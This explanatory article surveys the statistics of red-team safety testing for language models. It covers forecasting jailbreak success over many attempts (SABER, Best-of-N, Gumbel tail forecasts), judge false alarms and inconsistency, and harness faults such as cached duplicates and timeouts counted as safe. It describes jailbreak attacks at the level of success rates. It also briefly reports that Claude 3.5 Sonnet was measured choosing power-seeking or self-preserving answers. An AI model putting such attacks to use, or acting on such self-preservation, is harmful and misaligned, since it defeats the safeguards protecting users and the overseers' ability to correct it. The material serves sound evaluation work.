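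The intervals so far assume that the tester chose the number of attempts in advance. It is tempting to stop at the first failure and report one failure in however many attempts it took. If the first failure comes at attempt T, the estimate is 1/T, and its average over many tests is

−p × ln(p)/(1 − p).

If a tester stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of attempts, the estimate is too high on average. For a true failure rate of 1%, it averages 4.7%, because early failures inflate it. A failure on the first attempt gives an estimate of 100%, and one on the second gives 50%. A tester can avoid this bias by deciding in advance to stop at the c-th failure, where c is at least 2, and reporting (c − 1)/(T − 1), where T is the total number of attempts. This estimate is correct on average.

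Stopping when the estimate looks stable can instead bias it downward. Broadwater suggests ending a test once the estimate has settled to within a chosen tolerance, but an estimate looks most settled when no failure has appeared yet. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, and a tester stops after 20 attempts if all were safe and otherwise continues to 100. The test will stop early 67% of the time and report a rate of zero. Averaged over many such tests, the estimate is 0.93%, less than half the true rate.

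Restarting the count after each failure is worse still, because a tester who dismisses failures as flukes will eventually see 300 safe attempts in a row, even from a model that fails 1% of the time.

Ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests become less reliable if the tester keeps checking them as results come in. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that a standard interval's guarantee may fail when the data determine when to stop. The paper uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can therefore check after each attempt and stop at any time without losing that guarantee.

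One way to build such a method is *testing by betting*. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the rate being 1% or more. The money is multiplied by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, after each safe attempt and by 0.2 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 1%, these bets break even on average, and if it is higher, they lose money on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the tester continues. Reaching $20 is therefore valid evidence that the rate is below 1%. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to evaluate models with fewer labelled examples.

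With no failures, this bet reaches $20 after 373 attempts. A fixed-length test would need 299; the bet needs more because it lets the tester stop at any time. Each failure adds about 200 attempts. The tester must set the size of each bet before seeing its result, but can adjust later bets based on earlier results.

The bets also assume that the chance of failure on each new attempt doesn't depend on earlier outcomes. Testing a single request therefore requires a fresh session for each attempt. Testing the average over many requests requires drawing a new request for each attempt, because repeating a request would reintroduce clustering. Red teams often break this assumption by choosing their next input based on what has just failed. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops sequential tests that remain valid when the tester chooses inputs this way.

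## Can a small test predict what happens over many more attempts?

A red team that has stored 100 attempts per request can estimate ASR@100 directly, but not ASR@1000. Any forecast beyond 100 attempts depends on an assumption about the requests for which no attempt has succeeded yet. One method has predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts to within about two percentage points on average, for two models and three attacks. Forecasts over longer ranges are less certain.

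A service with millions of users has a different problem, because each user may ask something new and ask it only once. Its forecast depends on the few requests that are easiest to break, so it needs a different method from the forecast for a persistent attacker, which depends mainly on the requests that are hardest to break.

### Two simple forecasts that fail

Suppose ASR@100 is 30%, so 70% of requests produced no failure in 100 attempts. If every request had the same chance of failure on each attempt, each further 100 attempts would again leave 70% of the remaining requests without a failure. After 1,000 attempts, 0.7^10, or 2.8%, would remain, and ASR@1000 would be 97%. This forecast is too high whenever failure rates differ between requests, because those with high rates tend to fail early and the remaining requests have lower rates.

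A tester could instead put each request's observed failure rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts, and average the results. This forecast tends to be too low. A request that fails on 0.1% of attempts has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts. If it shows none, its forecast is zero for any N, although the true chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

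### How SABER estimates the hard requests

Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER, which estimates how many requests have very low failure rates without having to identify them. It assumes that p varies from request to request according to a *Beta distribution*, in which the density of requests at rate p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The tester estimates the two positive numbers a and b from the data. The value of a sets the shape of the distribution near zero. When a is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many requests have very low failure rates.

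SABER also assumes that attempts are independent and that each request's p stays fixed. A request then survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, and averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

1 − ASR@N = Γ(a + b) × Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the right-hand side is very close to C × N^(−a), where C depends on a and b but not on N.

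After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have failed and most with p well below it have not, so the requests that remain are roughly those with p below 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^a. Setting x to 1/N gives N^(−a), which is why the share of requests that have not failed falls as a power of N.

The tester already has a direct estimate of ASR@n, where n is the number of attempts made at each request. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the one for n attempts removes C and leaves the anchored version:

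ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

If ASR@100 is 30% and a = 0.4, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the surviving share of requests by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398. That share falls from 70% to 28%, so ASR@1000 is 72%, compared with the 97% that a single shared rate would give. At 10,000 attempts, ASR would rise to 89%.

A smaller a means slower growth, because more requests have rates near zero. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite in one passage, which contradicts their own formula.) In this example, reaching an ASR of 95% would take about 73,000 attempts per request if a is 0.4 and about 2,700 if a is 0.8.

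To estimate a, SABER finds the values of a and b that make the observed failure counts most probable. If a request produces zero failures in 100 attempts, this method allows for many small values of p rather than assuming p is zero. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request estimated a nearly as well as 1,000 did. With a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave the best estimate of a.

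### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini as the targets. They used three attacks: one made random changes to the letters of a request, ADV-LLM (a trained model) added text to the end of it, and Jailbreak-R1 (a reasoning model) rewrote it. With two judges, there were 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. For each combination, the researchers collected 10,000 attempts per request to measure ASR@1000 accurately, then drew 100 of those attempts per request and used them to forecast it.

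The table shows the results under the HarmBench classifier, which was the more lenient judge in all six cases. "Observed rates" is the forecast calculated from each request's own failure rate.

| Attack | Target | Actual ASR@1000 | Observed rates | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
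| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Across all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the observed rates. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract's figure of 1.66 matches the average of the 12 individual results.) SABER's forecast was too low in nine cases and too high in two.

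These errors look small partly because the attacks were so successful. In half of the combinations, the actual ASR@1000 was above 97%, which leaves little room for a large error in percentage points. For Jailbreak-R1 against Llama, SABER's prediction was off by only 2.3 points, but it predicted that all 1,000 attempts would fail for 3.6% of requests, when the actual figure was 1.3%.

The experiment also shows why a ranking of attacks based on a few attempts can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random text changes on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. The fitted values of a were 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes about 31% and 57% of the surviving requests, respectively.

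Earlier forecasts fitted a curve without modelling individual requests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that −log(ASR@N), where ASR@N is the attack success rate after N attempts, fell roughly as a power of N, a straight line on logarithmic scales. Lines fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 7,200 with errors of 6.3% for image attacks and 2.5% for audio attacks, but they were consistently too low for models with high final attack success rates.

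Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe problems with such lines. The points on the curve aren't independent because they all come from the same attempts, and easy requests can set the slope at small N even if hard ones determine it at larger N. Some fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%. Before SABER, they had fitted a Beta distribution to failure counts. They also proposed giving each new attempt to the request with the fewest failures so far, since the hardest requests matter most at large N. This helped in simulations with a few very hard requests, but its separate benefit was difficult to measure on real data.

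### The curve can change shape

SABER's formula holds only if there are requests with rates arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens if even the safest request has some minimum failure rate. In the notation used for SABER, the surviving share is then approximately

1 − ASR@N = C × N^(−a) × e^(−μN)

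where μ is close to that minimum rate when the rate is small. The first part falls as a power of N, and the second falls exponentially.

A small test can easily miss the exponential part. A minimum rate of 0.1% reduces the surviving share by only about 10% over the first 100 attempts, but by 63% over 1,000. In the earlier example, ASR@1000 would be 89% instead of 72%.

Halder and colleagues found the power-law form on small Llama and OLMo models without an attack, and the faster form when they added attack text optimised by an algorithm. A stronger GPT model kept the power-law form even under attack. So a curve measured on one model, or with one attack, may not predict the shape for another. An earlier case fits the same explanation. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports that success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law because the attack succeeded on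 every request within the available attempts, leaving no group of requests with success rates near zero.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential end of the curve can result from testing a small set of requests. Once only the hardest request survives, the curve follows that request's chance of surviving, which falls exponentially. A larger set would probably contain harder requests and follow the slower curve for longer. The exponential end is therefore accurate for the listed requests but misleading for a tester who wants to generalise to others.

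Biroli also tested SABER's Beta distribution over a longer range, using 400 harmful requests, two small Qwen models and an attack that added random noise to the model's internal representation of each request. Biroli fitted the forecasts to 100 noisy versions of each request and compared them with results for 10,000. The power a kept rising with N, whereas SABER assumes it is constant. A *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, predicted better. Its estimates of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER on the two models.

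A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with extremely low rates than a Beta distribution, so it predicts faster growth at large N. That could explain why SABER's errors were mostly underestimates. On the smaller Qwen model, however, the practical difference was tiny, because the two forecasts separated only after more than 99.9% of requests had failed. Biroli also drew 300 responses to each of the 100 noisy versions, or 30,000 per request, so the result is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about what a small test can predict.

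### Many users who each ask once

For a service whose users send different requests, the average failure rate is enough to calculate the chance of at least one failure. If each of n users sends a request drawn at random from the same population, that chance is 1 − (1 − m)^n, where m is the average failure rate over the population. This average is hard to measure because a few rare requests may account for most of it, and a small test may contain none of them.

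Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst unseen requests will be. They call a request's per-attempt failure rate its *elicitation probability*. Even if no attempt in the test fails, some requests have higher elicitation probabilities than others. The highest probabilities rise as more requests are tested, and the pattern of that rise can indicate how high they would get in a larger set.

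Their method relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* form and proceed as follows:

1. Measure p for every request in the test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
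2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, extend it to a share of one in n, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

A straight line in these scores means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log p by the same fraction. Suppose the top 1% of requests in a test have p of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% have p of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 requests, would shrink it to about −1.8, so the worst of those requests should fail about 1.7% of the time.

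Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast the highest p among n requests, the share of requests with p above some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one attempt. The last forecast is the closest to what the operator of a public service needs to know.

### How accurate were these forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their versions without safety training. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling full answers. This makes the forecasts easy to check, but it misses every other wording of the same information.

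The Gumbel forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler method in 72%.

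Forecasts based on 1,000 requests predicted the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 requests with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. That may be accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to estimate how many failures a service will have.

A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues was closer to an ordinary safety test. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They then forecast the highest probability that any one request would produce an answer with the keyword. Their forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

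The method also worked on failures that no attacker had provoked. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability, across many system prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

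Later evidence is mixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But the larger group was only 2.3 times as big as the smaller one, and the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would usually put versions of the same request in both groups.

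Forecasts were less accurate for real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the Gumbel method to prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

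Schwarzer and Niekum trace these errors to three sources. Chance affects which requests end up in the test, which tends to make the forecast too high. The true relationship may bend away from a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. The test may also lack some rare kind of request, and that makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a service that receives ten billion prompts will receive about 100 dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues generated the requests for each substance in the same way, so missing kinds of request were probably less of a problem in their experiment.

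Fitting a better curve cannot supply information about a kind of request that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They caution that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

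Researchers can also measure very small values of p with less computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts sampling towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in a failure. It chooses these responses using signals from inside the model, so a tester who can see only finished responses couldn't use it.

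### What the forecasts take for granted

SABER's Beta distribution gives every request a failure rate above zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. But some requests may never fail, for example because a filter blocks them before the model answers. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that sets aside a share of such requests, which caps the forecast below 100%, and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) includes a similar ceiling. Suppose 40% of requests can never fail in the example with ASR@100 at 30% and a = 0.4. After 100 attempts, 70% of requests have not failed, but only 30% of the original total still can. By the 1,000th attempt, that 30% shrinks to 12%. ASR@1000 would then be 48% instead of 72%, and it could never exceed 60%. The size of the ceiling is largely a guess, though, because 100 safe attempts can't distinguish a failure rate of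 zero from one of 0.1%.

The Beta shape may also be wrong for the rest of the requests. It passed a statistical check in nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. The borderline case had SABER's largest error, 6.05 points. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the researchers had to add a group of requests that never fail before they could apply the method to their own attack, and the fit was still poor. A single Beta distribution couldn't describe both the requests that failed on nearly every attempt and the many others that rarely failed.

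Even if the shape is right, uncertainty about a can change the forecast considerably. If a could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast of 72% becomes a range from 65% to 78%. Feng and colleagues propose a confidence interval for the anchored formula that accounts for uncertainty in a but treats ASR@n as exact. But with 159 requests drawn from a wider population, an ASR@100 of 30% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

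A tester can check a forecast by fitting it to the first 20 stored attempts per request and comparing its prediction with the result after 100. If the two match poorly, the tester has good reason not to extrapolate further. A good match is weaker evidence in favour of extrapolating, because an exponential part like the one Halder and colleagues describe may be barely visible within 100 attempts.

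None of these methods covers an attacker who learns from each refusal. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that depend on earlier responses, and Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt. SABER's value of *a* is specific to one combination of attack, model and judge, so it can't predict the effect of a better attack, such as the new ones in CAISI's experiment.

The users' requests may change as well. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of requests can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ greatly in their worst cases. The model or its filters can also change before an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters did between two tests.

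Limits on accounts can make a long forecast unnecessary. If blocking limits an attacker to 100 attempts, the red team needs only ASR@100, which it can measure directly. These limits reduce the risk from a large number of users much less, because a million users who each send one request never reach them.

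## How can the test itself create or hide variation?

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct and every attempt is new. But judges make mistakes, and each extra attempt gives them another chance to make one. Test software can also hide variation, for instance by recording the same response a hundred times.

### False alarms add up

Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly labels 1% of its safe responses unsafe. With one response per input, the measured failure rate is 1%. With 100 responses per input, if any unsafe label counts as a failure, the measured rate rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63% of inputs. The model then gets the same ASR@100 as a correctly judged model that fails on 1% of attempts.

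To keep the false ASR@100 below 5%, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 safe responses. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take almost 6,000 responses that humans had labelled safe, with no false alarms from the judge.

The 63% figure assumes that false alarms occur at random. If the judge makes the same mistake every time on 1% of inputs and never on the others, the false ASR@100 is only 1%. An error rate measured on single responses therefore isn't enough to predict the error in ASR@100. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers also check the judge on the full procedure, including any step that selects one response from many.

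Missed failures usually distort ASR@N less. If a model fails on 1% of attempts and the judge misses one failure in five at random, the reported ASR@100 falls from 63% to 55%. The drop is modest because the model fails more than once on some inputs, and the judge has to catch only one of those failures. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, more attempts won't reveal it.

### The same responses under different judges

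Nguyen and colleagues scored their 100 responses to each of 50 unchanged requests in three ways and also read through them informally.

| Judge | What counts as a success | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | The response contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Trained classifier | The risk score is above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model | The response answers the request specifically and convincingly | 50% |
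| Informal manual check | The researcher considers it a success | about 42% |

Small error rates could produce most of these gaps. The language-model judge found successes on 25 requests and the manual check on about 21. If the manual check was right and the judge missed nothing, a false-alarm rate of 0.15% per response would account for the other four. A rate of about 1.1% would account for the classifier's gap. However, the manual figure is rough because it relies on one person's subjective criteria.

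Unlike the others, the keyword search only checks for refusal phrases, so it can count a useless response as a successful attack. In another part of the study, it counted one attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, compared with 2.7% for the language-model judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses to that attack and found that 31 just restated the request.

Larger comparisons show similar gaps. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 310,000 stored responses to a language-model judge and a safety classifier, which agreed on 87.6% of them. In one set of 10,000 responses, the judge labelled 1.9% harmful and the classifier labelled 18.2% harmful. Their ASR@100 was 41% under the judge and 99% under the classifier. The classifier tends to flag responses that repeat a harmful request without fulfilling it.

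When ASR@N is close to 100%, it can also hide a difference between judges. On another set, replacing a weaker judge with a stronger one cut the per-attempt rate from 67.3% to 51.8%, but ASR@100 was 98% with both.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open models and five attack methods, one of which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. People considered only 1,437 harmful, so about 78% of the judge's flags were false positives. (One sentence in the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the paper's counts and the rest of its description support this reading.) The bar for calling a response harmful wasn't especially high, since partial compliance counted even if the information was wrong.

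The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were right only slightly more than half the time. They would do much better on a whole test, because the subset left out the plain refusals that make up most responses and are easy to label. But ASR@N depends on the flagged responses, which these judges labelled poorly. On one small model, correcting for false alarms moved the attack that made the most attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest.

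### Different labels for the same response

A language-model judge writes its verdict by sampling tokens, so it can label the same response safe on one run and unsafe on the next. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found this problem in aisev, an open-source safety testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time.

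Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it could choose only its most probable token, made its verdicts more consistent, but not fully consistent. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts at that setting. Seven borderline items can't show how common such changes are in a whole test.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, also found that safety judges' votes changed between runs at temperature zero. The judges compared two responses and picked the safer one. Their votes changed when they gave both responses nearly equal scores, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out may just mean that the responses are about equally safe. They recommend repeating the judgement and averaging the results.

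In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) proposed counting an attack prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. Compared with using a single verdict, this lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge. A natural interpretation is that the attacks worked only some of the time.

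However, setting the judge's temperature to zero eliminated the drop, and one verdict gave the same success rate as ten. If the target model had produced a new response for each verdict, some responses should have differed in safety and the rate should still have fallen. The test therefore measured the judge's consistency, not the target model's.

In one of their examples, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and the judge calls each of the other three harmful half the time. A single round of judging gives a success rate of 85% on average, but it could give anything from 70% to 100%. Under the ten-verdict rule, each borderline response has only about a 0.1% chance of counting, so the rate falls to 70%, a 15-point drop that comes entirely from the judge.

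Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a response judged harmful ten times is harmful, but a judge can make the same mistake ten times. Requiring ten harmful verdicts can also hide real failures, because a judge that recognises a given harmful response 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The size of the reported drop is also uncertain, because the main text describes a test set of ten prompts and the appendix gives 1,000.

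### A hundred copies of one attempt

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite problem in their own data. One of their attacks sent an identical prompt every time, and the target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the 100 stored responses for each goal were the same apart from small differences caused by batching. Each response looked normal because the model had written it. The researchers noticed the fault only when they counted the distinct prompts while preparing a larger run. They then checked 95 stored sets of results and found it in several earlier experiments.

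A greedy test can hide failures that would appear under sampling, even if it is repeated 100 times and produces the same refusal each time. A tester who mistook those identical refusals for independent attempts would also believe that the refusals ruled out failure rates above 3%.

The researchers raised the temperature to 1 for every attack and reran the whole experiment. They also recommend checking for repeated responses by counting the distinct responses to each input, taking the median across inputs and dividing it by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that almost every response is different, while 100 identical responses give 0.01. In the rerun, the main experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

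A low score doesn't always indicate a fault. A filter that blocks a request usually returns a fixed refusal message, so 100 genuine attempts can produce 100 identical texts. A model that refuses firmly may also use almost the same words each time. Zhang and colleagues treat a low score as a reason to investigate, because automatically rejecting these results would exclude some of the strongest defences.

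A high score doesn't prove that the attempts were independent, because batching at temperature zero can change a response's wording without changing whether the model refuses. The temperature and seed of every call are worth recording.

Saved responses can cause the same fault. Test software often keeps a cache so that an interrupted run can resume without paying for the same calls twice. If the software looks up responses by prompt and settings alone, attempts 2 to 100 will all return the response from attempt 1. Adding the attempt number to the lookup prevents this. (A server that reuses its computation on the beginning of a prompt doesn't cause this problem, because it still samples a new response.)

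### A safety check that varies between attempts

Testing only at temperature zero could also have hidden a weakness in one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues studied. They compared two defences on Gemma 2 9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. One was a self-check, which instructs the model to assess the request before answering, within the same response. The other was a separate classifier that screens the request before the model sees it.

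The self-check, the defence mentioned earlier, stopped 99.8% of attempts but still failed on 12 goals. The classifier stopped 95.6% of attempts and failed on 10 goals. The self-check was clearly better on single attempts but not against retries, where a gap of two goals is too small to show which defence is better.

The classifier's failures were much more concentrated than the self-check's. With the classifier, there were about 444 harmful responses across 10 goals, or about 44 per goal, compared with only 23 across 12 goals, or about two per goal, with the self-check. The classifier usually gives the same verdict on the same request, so resending a blocked request gains little. In a test on another model, it gave the same verdict on all 100 copies of the request for 96 of 100 goals. The self-check's verdict is part of a sampled response, so each retry gets a new one.

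When the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, the number of goals lost with the self-check fell from 12 to none. With the classifier it fell from 10 to 9, and with no defence from 97 to 74. A tester who used only temperature zero would have seen none of the self-check's failures. On three other models, goals lost with the self-check also fell, from 59 to 16, 17 to 1 and 25 to 14.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause, since changing the temperature also changes how readily a model complies. Their best evidence comes from a defence that puts a similar question to a separate model at temperature zero. On the three smaller models, removing sampling affected that defence much less than the self-check. On the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers advise developers to keep the safety check separate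 from the answer, but didn't measure whether doing so slows the system down or makes it refuse more harmless requests.

### Missing responses and failed calls

Long tests lose some responses to timeouts, and the software has to record something in their place. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 5% of attempts. These answers are long, so 60% of them exceed the time limit, while all the short refusals finish in time. If the software counts a timeout as safe, the measured failure rate is 2%.

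Leaving out the timeouts raises the estimate only to 2.1%. Retrying each one until a response arrives gives the same 2.1%, because short refusals are also more likely to finish in time on a retry. A longer time limit would fix the problem. Without one, the tester can report a range from 2% (if every missing response was safe) to 5% (if every one was harmful).

Calls to the judge can also fail, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the standard software for HarmBench then labels the response safe. An outage or an exhausted quota therefore makes a model look safer without producing an error. They accept results only if the number of judged responses is correct, the software could read every verdict in its normal format, and the run finished successfully.

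If some verdicts are still missing, you may be able to work out how much they could change the result. In two sets of 10,000 responses, Zhang and colleagues lost 102 and 44 verdicts. In one set, every missing verdict belonged to a goal on which another attempt had already succeeded, so ASR@100 couldn't change. In the other, the missing verdicts could raise ASR@100 from 83% to at most 84%.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, handles unreadable verdicts well. If the judge's output had a formatting error but still contained a clear verdict, the software extracted that verdict without asking the judge again. If it couldn't recover a verdict after a limited number of retries, it excluded the item and logged it. The researchers also reran a published OpenAI evaluation to check that their software gave a comparable score, a useful way to find faults before a new test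 begins.

### Blocked accounts and changing services

Services often limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. If a test exceeds the limit, the service returns an error, which the testing software should not count as a refusal. Some software then switches to a backup model, so the results mix responses from two models. A limit can also end a run early, and if the inputs are ordered by category, the last categories may get few attempts or none.

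Account suspensions are harder to handle because the test itself can trigger them. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because harmful requests often led to suspensions, which could interrupt runs and bias the results. Suppose a model fails on 4% of attempts, and the provider blocks the account after 400 of 1,000 planned attempts. If the software counts the other 600 as safe, the reported failure rate is 1.6%.

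Whether those 600 blocked attempts belong in the results depends on what the tester is measuring. They are missing data if the tester wants the model's own failure rate. But if the tester wants the risk from an attacker with one account, the block is a real protection, and the tester should report how many attempts the attacker got before it. If harmful answers make a suspension more likely, the run will tend to end soon after a failure, which can bias the estimate in the same way as choosing to stop at the first failure.

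A provider may also change the model or its filters during a test. If the tester finishes all 100 attempts at one input before starting the next, and a new filter arrives halfway through, the inputs tested before the change will look riskier than those tested after it, even if they are not. If the tester instead sends every input once per round for 100 rounds, the failure rate will fall across all inputs at about the same time, so the tester can see when the service changed.

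### Measuring and correcting judge errors

If testers store every response, they can run the judge again on the same responses and measure its inconsistency separately from the model's. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies methods from wargaming to AI judges, calls the share of verdicts that change between two such runs the *noise floor*. Suppose repeated attempts receive different safety labels on 5% of inputs. If the labels also change on 4% of inputs when the judge regrades one stored response per input, most of the apparent variation may come from the judge.

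The noise floor also helps when comparing test set-ups. In the same paper, changing the software around the judge altered 5.0% of outcomes under one set of rules. The researchers couldn't tell how much of that was noise without repeating the grading under each version of the software.

Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces random errors. If a judge mislabels a response 10% of the time, independently on each run, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Regrading should cover some of the responses the judge labelled safe as well as those it flagged. Regrading only the flagged responses can remove false alarms but can't find missed failures, so it can only lower the reported failure rate.

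Running a judge repeatedly doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time, and adding other judges may not help much. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three had all mislabelled.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If only 22% of flagged responses are really harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a request has produced at least one harmful response rises from 22% with one flagged response to 71% with five. The gain is smaller if the judge repeatedly misclassifies similar answers to the same request.

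Human labels are the best check, but people have to read a random sample of the responses that the judge labelled safe as well as the ones it flagged. Suppose the judge flags 150 of 10,000 responses and people confirm 60 as failures. The failure rate is then at least 0.6%. If people also read 500 randomly chosen responses from the other 9,850 and find no failures, then by the rule of three up to 0.6% of those 9,850 could still be failures, or about 59 more. The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 1.2%. Kadadekar's manual review of apparent label changes removed many false ones, but such a review can't find changes that the scoring missed.

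When people can't read every flagged response, a tester can correct the overall rate with an equation that Nguyen and colleagues give. Let a be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge catches and f its false-alarm rate. The share of responses that the judge labels unsafe is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Solving for the true rate gives

a = (share labelled unsafe − f) / (t − f).

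If the judge labels 3% of responses unsafe, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, the true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%.

This correction depends on accurate estimates of t and f. If the 1% false-alarm rate comes from 10 errors in 1,000 safe responses, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.7%, even if t is exactly right. The error rates also have to be measured on responses similar to those being tested, because a judge's accuracy may vary widely between models and attacks.

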